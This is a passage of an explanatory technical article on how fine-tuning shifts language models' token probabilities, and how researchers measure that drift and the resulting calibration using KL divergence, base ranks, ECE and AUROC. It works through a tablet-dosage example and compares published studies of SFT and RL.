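# How fine-tuning shifts a language model's token distribution, and what the shift does to calibration and reliability

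## What are token distributions, distance and calibration?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Together, these probabilities are the model's token distribution for that context. To write, the model picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

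Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large general corpus. This stage is called pretraining, and a model with no other training is called a pretrained model. Nearly all the models people use have then been fine-tuned, which means trained further on something narrower, such as medical notes, example answers to questions, or the model's own attempts at mathematics problems. Fine-tuning changes the model's token distributions, mostly by design. But the same probabilities also serve as the model's confidence in what it writes, so changing them can make that confidence more or less trustworthy, and can make the model lose abilities it had before. Telling these effects apart requires measuring how far the probabilities have moved and how well they match the facts. Researchers use several measures of each, and two measures can give quite different impressions of the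 same pair of models.

One small example will serve for most of the definitions. Suppose a model reads the words "Take one tablet" and only three tokens can follow. The starting model is the model as it stands before the fine-tuning under discussion. Developers fine-tune it on a pharmacy's leaflets, where "daily" is the usual wording, and its probabilities change like this:

| Next token | Starting model | Tuned model | ln(tuned ÷ starting) |
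|---|---|---|---|
| daily | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.251 |
| once | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.916 |
| twice | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.609 |

### Log loss, perplexity and entropy

Log loss scores a model's predictions against real text. It is the average, over all positions, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026) describes the same calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, under the name cross-entropy loss. A confident prediction adds little to the loss if it is right but a lot if it is wrong. If the leaflet continues with "daily", the loss at that position is 0.36 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the starting model and 0.11 for the tuned model. If it continues with "twice", the loss is 2.30 for the starting model and 3.91 for the tuned model.

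Perplexity is the exponential of log loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model predicts as well, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. People use the terms loosely. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats perplexity and cross-entropy loss as equivalent, and charts often show "log-perplexity", which is another name for log loss.

Log loss is always measured on a particular text. The figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 cover 13 of its models and, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), come from one fixed held-out set of the company's own code. They are little guide to how well the same models predict the text of leaflets. Log loss also depends on how a model cuts text into tokens, a problem Mowshowitz (2026) raises in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure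 of Intelligence*. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 120 nats on the same 400-byte passage. If one cuts it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log losses per token are 1.2 and 1.5 and their perplexities 3.3 and 4.5, though they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives 0.3 nats per byte for both.

Published loss curves are also of limited use for studying fine-tuning, because pretraining loss describes the model before fine-tuning begins. As Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

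Entropy measures how spread out a token distribution is, with no reference to what came next:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It equals the log loss the model would incur if the text followed the model's own probabilities exactly. In the example it falls from about 0.80 to 0.38 nats, so fine-tuning has sharpened the distribution. Whether the sharpening was justified is a separate matter, and entropy cannot settle it. Nor can it tell apart two reasons for a spread-out distribution. Doctors may really prescribe the tablet in different ways, which is uncertainty in the world (the literature calls it aleatoric), or the model may simply lack the fact (epistemic uncertainty). A developer would treat those cases differently, since more training helps only with the second.

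### Three ways of training further

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction training on chosen examples, usually questions paired with good answers. Each step raises the probability of the token in the example and lowers the combined probability of all other tokens, since probabilities sum to one. Training raises the example token's probability even if the model gave it almost none before.

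Continued pretraining keeps the pretraining objective but uses raw text from one domain, usually a lot of it. The text might be years of clinical notes, with no questions or model answers.

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning trains a model on text it writes itself, whereas SFT examples may come from anywhere. The model produces several answers, a reward scores them, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the better answers and lowers it for those in the worse ones. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human preferences, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. Because the answers are sampled from the model's own distribution, a token with probability 0.001 appears about once in a thousand tries, so the reward rarely affects it.

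Developers often use these methods in sequence. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual recipe for an assistant, which is SFT on instructions followed by RLHF. The starting model for one stage may therefore already be fine-tuned, so a figure for how far a model has moved means little unless the reader knows which model it was measured from.

### Two distances that are easy to confuse

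Any study of fine-tuning involves three bodies of text: the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data, and the test data used to judge the model. The distance between any two of them is called a data shift. For example, the pharmacy's leaflets may differ a good deal from the general web, and the hospital letters on which the pharmacy later tests its model may differ from both.

Model drift is the distance between the token distributions of the starting model and the tuned model on the same contexts. A large data shift makes large drift possible but doesn't guarantee it. If training on the leaflets stopped early, the model might move only halfway toward their distribution, to probabilities of 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06. Stopping early would make the drift smaller without changing how far the leaflets are from the web.

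### KL divergence and its two directions

The standard measure for both distances is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two token distributions $p$ and $q$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

In words: average the log ratio over the tokens that $p$ would produce. With the tuned model as $p$ and the starting model as $q$, the last column of the table gives 0.90 × 0.251 − 0.08 × 0.916 − 0.02 × 1.609, or about 0.121 nats. The result has a direct reading as extra log loss. If leaflets really follow the tuned model's probabilities, the tuned model incurs 0.375 nats per token on them and the starting model 0.496, and the difference is the 0.121. (The model that stopped halfway has drifted only 0.026 from the start.)

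Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence. KL(starting‖tuned) is about 0.168 nats, because the average now runs over the tokens that the starting model would produce. One in ten of those is "twice", which the tuned model has cut to a fifth of its old probability. If fine-tuning removed "twice" altogether and gave its share to "daily", KL(starting‖tuned) would be infinite, while KL(tuned‖starting) would rise only to about 0.18. KL(tuned‖starting) is large when the tuned model writes things that the starting model found improbable, and KL(starting‖tuned) is large when the tuned model has dropped things that the starting model used to write. Someone worried about lost abilities would presumably want to control KL(starting‖tuned), but RLHF controls KL(tuned‖starting), by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward in the training objective. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence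 Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains that this penalty guards against over-optimising the reward and keeps the model fluent.

Neither number shows which tokens' probabilities changed or whether the change affected meaning. "Once" will nearly always begin "once a day", which means the same as "daily". If the two are merged, the starting model gives one dose a day a probability of 0.90 and the tuned model gives it 0.98. KL(tuned‖starting) on the merged distributions is 0.051, so more than half of the original 0.121 came from a change in wording.

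### Jensen–Shannon divergence and base rank

The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the question of direction by comparing each distribution with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

In the example, $m$ is (0.80, 0.14, 0.06) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.034. The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), prefers this measure to KL for comparing models before and after RL. It is symmetric, and it stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. It also cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, so a few extreme positions do not dominate an average. However, it does not show whether the model took up new tokens or dropped old ones. The same change is 0.121 or 0.168 in KL, depending on the direction, so figures from papers that use different measures cannot be compared directly.

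Zero probabilities often arise because many systems sample only from the top of the distribution. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities total at least p, discards the rest and rescales. With p at 0.85, the starting model in the example keeps "daily" and "once", while the tuned model keeps only "daily". KL(starting‖tuned) is then infinite because the tuned model gives "once" zero probability, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises from 0.034 to 0.084, even though neither model has changed. The Qwen Pilot Team compute their divergences on truncated distributions like these, reasoning that models sample from them in practice. They also repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions, and their main pattern held.

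Lin and colleagues took a blunter approach. They let the tuned model write an answer, always choosing its most likely token, and then looked up each chosen token's position in the starting model's ranking, called its base rank. A token with base rank 1 is unshifted, one with rank 2 or 3 is marginal, and one beyond rank 3 is shifted. *ADEPT* (2025) later adopted the same cut-offs for continued pretraining on a domain, as did *The Imitation Game* (2026) for both SFT and RL. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) adopted them for RL on reasoning problems and used the share of tokens beyond rank 3 as its summary figure.

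Base rank is easy to read and count, and it lets a researcher list the words that changed, but it discards the probabilities. In the tablet example, the tuned model chooses "daily", which the starting model also ranked first. The position therefore counts as unshifted even though the top probability rose from 0.70 to 0.90, which is the change that matters for studying confidence. Conversely, when many tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny change can move a token from fifth place to first. A high share of unshifted tokens therefore shows that the two models would mostly choose the same next word, but not that they would give it the same probability. Lin and colleagues partly address this by also reporting KL and the starting model's probability for the chosen token.

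### The contexts decide the answer

All these measures compare the two models on a set of contexts, and the choice of contexts can affect the result as much as the choice of formula. Fine-tuning a model on medicine leaflets may greatly change its predictions after "Take one tablet" but not after "The French Revolution began in". The measured drift would then look large when averaged over leaflets but may disappear when averaged over encyclopedia articles.

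Base-rank studies and *Sparse but Critical* use contexts that the tuned model wrote. This measures how far the starting model would have to change at each step to follow the tuned model's path, but it also makes the starting model look more like the tuned model than it would when writing on its own. Lin and colleagues observe that an untuned model can produce a good answer fluently once the text contains an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The". The untuned model would rarely have written that opening itself, yet the difference shows up only in the first token or so, and the opening helps the untuned model match the tuned one at every later position. Since the divergence in their data shrinks as an answer goes on, longer answers also tend to have lower average divergence. To learn what the starting model would have done on its own, one must also compare the two models on text that the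 starting model wrote, or on text that neither wrote.

### Perplexity as a stand-in for data shift

Data shift is harder to measure than drift because a model's probabilities can be read directly, while the distribution of a body of text has to be estimated from samples, and the pretraining data of many models are secret. Researchers therefore use the starting model's perplexity on the fine-tuning text as a proxy. Low perplexity suggests that the text resembles what the model has already learned.

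The papers that do this differ in what they compare. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) scores three versions of the training answers under Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The original answers have a mean perplexity of 4.83, higher than that of answers a model has rephrased or written itself. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) uses the measure to compare reasoning text from a model's own RL run with reasoning text from GPT-4o. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the pretrained model's loss on each example as a proxy for familiarity, because nobody can change what a finished public model was trained on.

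The weakness of the shortcut follows from the arithmetic of KL. When text follows a distribution $t$ and the model's distribution is $q$, the log loss splits into two parts:

$$\text{log loss} = H(t) + \mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,q)$$

Only the second part is a distance. The first is the text's own unpredictability, which no model could remove. On the leaflets, the starting model's 0.496 nats consist of 0.375 from the leaflets' own variety and 0.121 from the mismatch. A list of telephone numbers would have high perplexity under any model, however many such lists it saw in pretraining, and repetitive legal boilerplate might have low perplexity even in a domain new to the model. Perplexity is therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of the same content, as with the rephrased answers, than for ranking medicine against law. It also depends on the model, since a larger model will usually have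 lower perplexity on the same text even when the pretraining corpus is the same.

### Estimating KL over whole answers

The KL figures above are for a single token position. For whole answers, the KL divergence is a sum over every string the models could write. Amini and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many such strings, so for neural models we can only estimate it.

The obvious way to estimate KL is to draw answers from the tuned model, compute the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for each answer, and average the results. This estimate is right on average but very noisy. In the tablet example, nine draws in ten give +0.251 and the tenth gives −0.916 or −1.609. The mean is the true KL, 0.121, but a single draw has a standard deviation of about 0.40, more than three times as large. True KL is never negative, but a small sample can easily give a negative estimate.

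Many RL libraries use a correction that John Schulman proposed in 2020. It adds $q/p - 1$ to each log ratio, a term that averages zero and makes every result non-negative. The results are 0.029 for "daily", 0.584 for "once" and 2.391 for "twice", and their average is still 0.121. The correction is risky for tokens like "twice", which the tuned model almost never writes but the starting model wrote much more often, because $q/p$ can become very large.

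Amini and colleagues propose sampling only the contexts and computing the exact KL over the full vocabulary at each position. In the one-position example, this gives 0.121 every time. The estimate cannot be negative, and it adds little computation because the model already has to produce the whole distribution to sample from it. They tested the methods on GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, before and after tuning it toward favourable film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 samples for each. With one sample per prompt, the plain estimate was 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Their method also gave 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Schulman's version gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, because of negative reviews to which the starting model assigned high probability. The choice of estimator also affects training, because RLHF uses the estimate at every step. When they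 trained 18 models with each method, 76% of the models with the best trade-off between reward and KL came from the exact-per-position version.

A cheaper route generates no text at all. Oyama and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, scored 1,018 models on 10,000 fixed passages from the Pile, a public pretraining corpus. For models $p$ and $q$ they then use the approximation

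$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(p,q) \approx \mathrm{Var}_x\left[\ln p(x) - \ln q(x)\right]$$

where $x$ runs over the passages. Two models are close if the gap between their log probabilities is much the same from passage to passage. Each model needs scoring only once, so comparing a thousand is practical. The approximation assumes that both models are already good approximations of whatever produced the passages. It is symmetric, too, although KL is not. For a model and a light fine-tune of it, tested on general text, this is probably acceptable. It looks shakier for a model that fine-tuning has carried a long way from that text.

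*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to provide reference values for KL divergence, in bits per byte of text. Across 66 pairs of models before and after fine-tuning, the median divergence was 0.40. The mean was 1.5, so a minority of fine-tuned models had moved much further than the rest. For comparison, training runs of one small model that differed only in their random seed ended about 0.12 apart, and random pairs from the same model family were 0.95 apart. Storing a model's weights at 8-bit precision, a routine way to save memory, produced a median divergence of 0.44, slightly more than fine-tuning did, so the size of a KL divergence evidently does not show whether anything important has changed. All of these values come from Pile text, and Kishino and colleagues did not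 examine how they would differ on text from another domain.

### Calibration

Distance describes how far a model has moved. Calibration concerns whether its confidence deserves belief. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write this as a condition on the predicted answer $k^\star$, the one with the highest probability:

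$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y_{k^\star} - c_{k^\star} \mid c_{k^\star}\right] = 0$$

Here $c_{k^\star}$ is the confidence and $y_{k^\star}$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They stress that the definition depends on the distribution of test questions. Suppose each model gives the same probabilities across many contexts like "Take one tablet". On leaflets, where the top token is right 90% of the time, the tuned model is calibrated and the starting model is underconfident. On general text, where the top token is right 70% of the time, the starting model is calibrated and the tuned model is overconfident by 20 points. A claim that a model is well calibrated therefore needs to specify the test.

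The usual picture of calibration is the reliability diagram. One sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the picture into one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

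where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $b$. Naeini and colleagues (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, used ten bins, and Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied the measure to neural networks.

For example, a model might give 100 answers, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. If 48 of the first group are right (80%) and 24 of the second (60%), the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.10.

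ECE has well-known faults. It ignores the direction of the error, so 0.06 could mean too much confidence or too little. It is also estimated from a finite sample, so the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers the name "estimated calibration error". The bins cause the most trouble. *Calibrate* (2022) warns that slightly changing the number of bins can drastically alter the diagram, and that overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Suppose 30 of the 40 less confident answers had been right instead of 24. The model would then be overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, and its ECE with two bins would be 0.12. With all 100 answers in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.78, so the ECE would be zero. Some newer work, including that of Nakkiran and colleagues, uses a smoothed version of the error.

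### Calibration is different from ranking

Users often want to know which answers to check first, which calibration does not measure. The standard measure for this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

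In the first worked case, with 72 right answers and 28 wrong, AUROC is about 0.62. Relabeling every 0.9 as 0.8 lowers the ECE from 0.06 to zero but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the order of the answers is the same. Giving all 100 answers a confidence of 0.72 also makes calibration perfect, but AUROC drops to 0.5 and the confidences are useless for deciding what to check. Conversely, a model that gives 0.99 to each of the 72 right answers and 0.98 to each of the 28 wrong ones ranks them perfectly but has an ECE of about 0.27.

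*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares plain sequence probability with a confidence measure built from the meanings of sampled answers. The meaning-based measure ranks answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 69.9 against 67.6 on a scale of 100, but its ECE is much worse, at 66.2 against 52.4. This measure is an entropy, not a probability, so its ECE depends partly on how one converts it into a number between zero and one. Even so, a claim that fine-tuning made a model's confidence "better" or "worse" can be true by AUROC and false by ECE, or the reverse.

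### What counts as the model's confidence

Papers on calibration also disagree about which number to call the confidence, and there are four main candidates.

Token probability is the simplest measure of a model's confidence. It works well when one token is the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice test where the model replies A, B, C or D. In longer answers, it is unclear which token's probability to use.

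The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities. This product tends to be low for long answers, so many studies take the $T$-th root for an answer of $T$ tokens. For example, "once a day" has three tokens, and if "a" and "day" are certain to follow "once", its probability under the starting model is 0.20 and the cube root is 0.58. The same calculation gives 0.46 for "twice a day". With 0.70 for "daily", the scores add up to 1.75, even though the three answers exclude one another. Length-normalised scores can still rank answers, but there is no reason to expect them to match frequencies. With or without the root, the score also mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about substance. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, treats this as a basic obstacle to applying older methods to language models.

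Semantic confidence is meant to separate the two. The researcher samples many answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the largest group's share of the answers. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to reduce each answer to a short canonical form, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In the tablet example, fine-tuning raises semantic confidence in one dose a day from 0.90 to 0.98, while the top token's probability rises from 0.70 to 0.90. Measuring the token's probability would therefore show a much larger gain in confidence than measuring semantic confidence. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups two answers if each logically entails the other and computes the entropy over the groups. Both measures require many samples per question and depend on correct grouping.

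Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states when asked how sure it is, such as "I am 80% sure." It requires no access to the model's probabilities, and it is the only kind of confidence most users will ever see. Because it is generated text, fine-tuning can change it. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models tend to give the same few high scores whether or not the answer is right.

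The four are not interchangeable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can have good token calibration and poor verbal calibration, or the reverse. It also lists hedging and refusal as signals that users read as doubt. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) tested several models on questions about images. GPT-4o-mini's verbal confidence had an ECE below 20 on a scale of 100, while the ECE of its token probabilities reached 44 on one benchmark and 49 on another.

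## Which token probabilities does fine-tuning change?

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in the training examples and lowers the probability of the alternatives. How far each probability moves depends largely on what the model predicted beforehand.

### One training step

A model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit $z_v$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

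$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the training text continues with token $y$, the log loss at that position is $-\ln p_y$, which equals $-z_y + \ln\sum_u e^{z_u}$. Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y]$$

The gradient for each token's logit is the token's predicted probability minus its target, which is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for every other token (a "one-hot" target). Training subtracts a multiple of this gradient from the logit.

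Suppose the starting model from the tablet example trains on a leaflet that continues with "once". With a step size of 1, much larger than real training would use, the result is:

| Next token | Probability before | Gradient | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| daily | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.39 |
| once | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.50 |
| twice | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.10 |

"Daily" loses most because the gradient on a wrong token equals its probability, so the largest cut always goes to the strongest rival.

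The push on the right token is one minus its probability. If the word in the leaflet had been "daily", which the model gave a probability of 0.70, the push would have been 0.30 and the probability would have risen only to 0.79. If it had been "twice", which the model gave 0.10, the push would have been 0.90 and the probability would have risen to 0.32. When the model already gives the right token 0.99, the push is only 0.01. Fine-tuning should therefore barely change the probabilities at many positions, at least when the model already predicts most of the training text well.

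### Varied and repeated examples

Fine-tuning on many examples follows the average of their gradients. If 90% of leaflets continue with "daily", 8% with "once" and 2% with "twice", the average gradient is the model's probabilities minus these frequencies, or (−0.20, +0.12, +0.08) for the starting model. This average reaches zero when the probabilities match the frequencies, so varied examples teach the model how often each wording occurs.

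If every step instead trains on the same leaflet with "once", the gradient reaches zero only when "once" has a probability of 1. Five steps of size 1 raise its probability from 0.20 to 0.50, 0.70, 0.79, 0.84 and 0.87. The increases shrink but don't stop, so the model becomes nearly certain of a wording that 8% of leaflets use.

Real datasets mix these cases because two examples rarely share exactly the same context. For instance, each leaflet names a different medicine. A model may first learn the overall frequency of "daily" across the leaflets. After several passes, a model with enough capacity can also learn which wording goes with which medicine. Training then pushes the probability of each context's single continuation towards 1.

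### How one example affects other answers and contexts

In the one-step table, the probability of "twice" rises from 0.100 to 0.102 even though its logit falls. The logit of "daily" falls much further, and the softmax redistributes the probability that "daily" loses. A token can therefore gain probability without appearing in the training data.

Training also affects contexts outside the data. It adjusts the model's weights, and every context uses the same weights. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses their framework to study models that refuse harmless requests, gives the effect of one small step as

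$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x') \approx -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x')\;\mathcal{K}(x',x)\;\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the training context, $y$ the token that followed it, $x'$ any other context, and $\eta$ the learning rate. It is easiest to read from the right:

- $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient on the logits, the predicted probability minus the target.
- $\mathcal{K}$ measures how far a change in the weights that moves the logits at $x$ also moves those at $x'$. Researchers call it the empirical neural tangent kernel.
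- $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log probability, taking account of the fact that probabilities sum to one.

For the tablet leaflet, $\mathcal{K}$ would be large for "Take one capsule" and presumably close to zero for a sentence about the French Revolution. Similarly, in a toy case with handwritten digits, training a model to label an image of a 4 as "4" also raises the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar. The formula holds for one small training step and one token. Whole answers are harder to analyze, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the formula only to an answer's first token.

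In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that this spillover explains why certain hallucinations grow stronger after fine-tuning. A model may use phrases or facts from the answer to one question when it answers another. The mechanism is plausible because the kernel reflects how similarly the model processes two questions, and similar questions can have different answers.

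Some methods also train on answers that the model should avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Lowering an answer's probability reverses the gradient, so the token that was already most likely gets the largest boost. If one step of size 1 penalizes "twice" in the starting model, "twice" falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and "once" falls from 0.20 to 0.14, while "daily" rises from 0.70 to 0.83, even though nothing in the training signal favoured it.

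Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and use it to explain why running DPO for too long on answers the model did not write can make even the preferred answers less likely. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the effect is stronger when the penalized answer was already improbable. Machine unlearning and some forms of RL also use negative gradients. Plain SFT does not, so its effects on the distribution need a separate explanation.

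### Chat tuning mostly shifts stylistic tokens

Lin and colleagues published the first widely known measurements of these changes in 2023. They had chat models answer 1,000 requests and checked how the pretrained versions ranked each token. In their main comparison, between Llama 2 and its chat version, the pretrained model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. They tested three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, two tuned with SFT alone and one with RLHF as well, and reported that 5% to 7% of tokens ranked below the top three.

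The tokens that shifted most were stylistic, such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "Remember", along with words used in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Factual words mostly did not shift. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the base and tuned models had the same most likely token for the breed's name and most of the details about its size. Lin and colleagues concluded that chat tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from pretraining.

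Part of this result comes from the contexts, since the pretrained model was continuing well-formed answers that the chat model had written. Soon after the fifth token, the average rank of the chat model's chosen token under the pretrained model fell below 5, and late in the answers the pretrained model could give that token a probability close to 1.

The conclusion also has support that does not depend on token ranks. Lin and colleagues gave untuned models a system prompt and three fixed examples of well-styled answers. In their evaluation, these models matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct, which was tuned with SFT, and Llama-2-70b-chat, which was tuned with SFT and RLHF. In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) report that models learn facts slowly during fine-tuning and need considerable capacity to do so, so a short round of chat tuning is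 unlikely to add many.

### Reinforcement learning changes a small share of positions

*Sparse but Critical* studies RL on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. It mainly compares Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, with two versions tuned by RL, one using SimpleRL and the other DAPO. Both methods sample a group of answers to each problem and reward those that score above the group's average. SimpleRL sets a stricter limit on how far the model can move than DAPO, which drops the usual KL penalty and lets a token's probability rise further in each round of updates.

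The RL-tuned models wrote 32 answers to each problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and the researchers calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the starting model at every position. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

Where the distributions differed, RL mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the starting model. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the RL model's most likely token was among the starting model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, both models had the same most likely token and only the probabilities changed. About 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 under the starting model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

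Sampling explains part of this, since RL can reward only what the model writes. The update rule also contributes. DAPO stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has grown by 28% in a round of updates, while the more common limit is 20%. Within one round, the 28% limit lets a token's probability rise from 0.50 to 0.64, but only from 0.01 to about 0.013.

On average, divergence was highest at the start of an answer, where the model chooses an approach. It fell through the middle and rose slightly near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual answers varied a lot, with high values scattered throughout. Numerals and operators mostly fell at low-divergence positions, while connecting words and reasoning terms were common at high-divergence ones. But the word alone predicts divergence poorly. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence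 positions, yet most of its occurrences had low divergence.

Positions with little change were mostly ones where the starting model was already confident, as we would expect from the gradient. SimpleRL's larger changes were concentrated where the starting model was unsure, but DAPO also overturned some confident predictions.

For comparison, the researchers applied SFT to the same starting model, making five passes over 42,000 examples of reasoning text distilled from DeepSeek-R1, another company's model. SFT changed many more positions, and changed them more. Divergence was elevated throughout the answers, again peaking at the start, and SFT more often promoted tokens that had low probability under the starting model.

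The comparison mixes the effects of method and data, because the SFT examples came from a different model while RL trained on the model's own attempts. The researchers also measured changes in the weights, this time using the same amount of data and number of steps for both methods. The relative change was about 2.4 times as large after SFT as after RL in the 32-billion-parameter model, and about 7 times as large in a 7-billion-parameter one. So the amount of training alone does not explain the difference, though the data may still contribute.

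### Comparing percentages from different studies

Two later papers use Lin and colleagues' categories. *The Imitation Game* compares SFT and RL on reasoning problems built from programming puzzles. *ADEPT* examines continued pretraining on medical and mathematical text. It compares ordinary training, which updates every weight, with its own method, which copies the few layers that matter least for general ability and trains only the copies.

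| Study | Training | Top choice unchanged | Ranked 2nd or 3rd before | Beyond 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | chat tuning | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| *The Imitation Game* | SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| *The Imitation Game* | RL | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| *ADEPT* | all weights, medicine | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| *ADEPT* | all weights, mathematics | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| *ADEPT* | added layers, medicine | 88.8% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
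| *ADEPT* | added layers, mathematics | 91.5% | 7.3% | 1.2% |

The figures in the first column cannot be used to rank the methods, or to conclude that chat tuning and SFT change about as much as medical pretraining, because they were measured on different material. Lin and colleagues used a chat model's answers to general requests, *The Imitation Game* used reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, and *ADEPT* used MMLU, a large set of general exam questions. Medical training might well look more disruptive on clinical notes than on exam questions about law or history.

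The starting models also differ. Lin and colleagues started from pretrained models, so their figures include the changes from learning to behave as an assistant. In *The Imitation Game*, all three possible starting models had already been instruction-tuned or trained on another model's reasoning, and the paper does not specify which one its percentages describe. Its SFT runs also used a learning rate five times as high as its RL runs and lasted about 1,500 steps, compared with 190 for RL. The finding that RL changes fewer tokens than SFT agrees with the Qwen results, but the size of the 16-point gap partly reflects these settings.

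Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies. In *ADEPT*, training only the added layers cut the share of heavily shifted tokens in medicine from 5.6% to 2.2% and changed which tokens shifted. After ordinary medical training, the most shifted tokens included "CIF", "Registered" and a chat formatting marker. After training only the added layers, they were words such as "diagnosis", "prescription" and "therapy". Lin and colleagues' finding that shifts are mostly stylistic therefore applies to chat tuning, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for training meant to teach a subject.

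*The Imitation Game* reports a similar contrast between SFT and RL. SFT shifted words such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid", which resemble the wording of the training problems, while RL shifted words such as "count", "sum" and "operation". The paper argues that SFT picked up the surface style of the data while RL adjusted the reasoning itself. Word lists are weak evidence for that, especially since only 0.2% of tokens shifted heavily under RL.

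### Does a small share of shifted tokens mean a small change?

Two models can agree on nearly every token and still almost never write the same answer, because each token becomes part of the context for the next and small differences add up. If disagreements were independent, the RL figure of 95.1% agreement on the top token would mean that the starting model agrees with the fine-tuned one at every position of a 100-token answer only about 0.7% of the time. With the SFT figure of 78.9%, the chance would fall to about 0.9% after 20 tokens.

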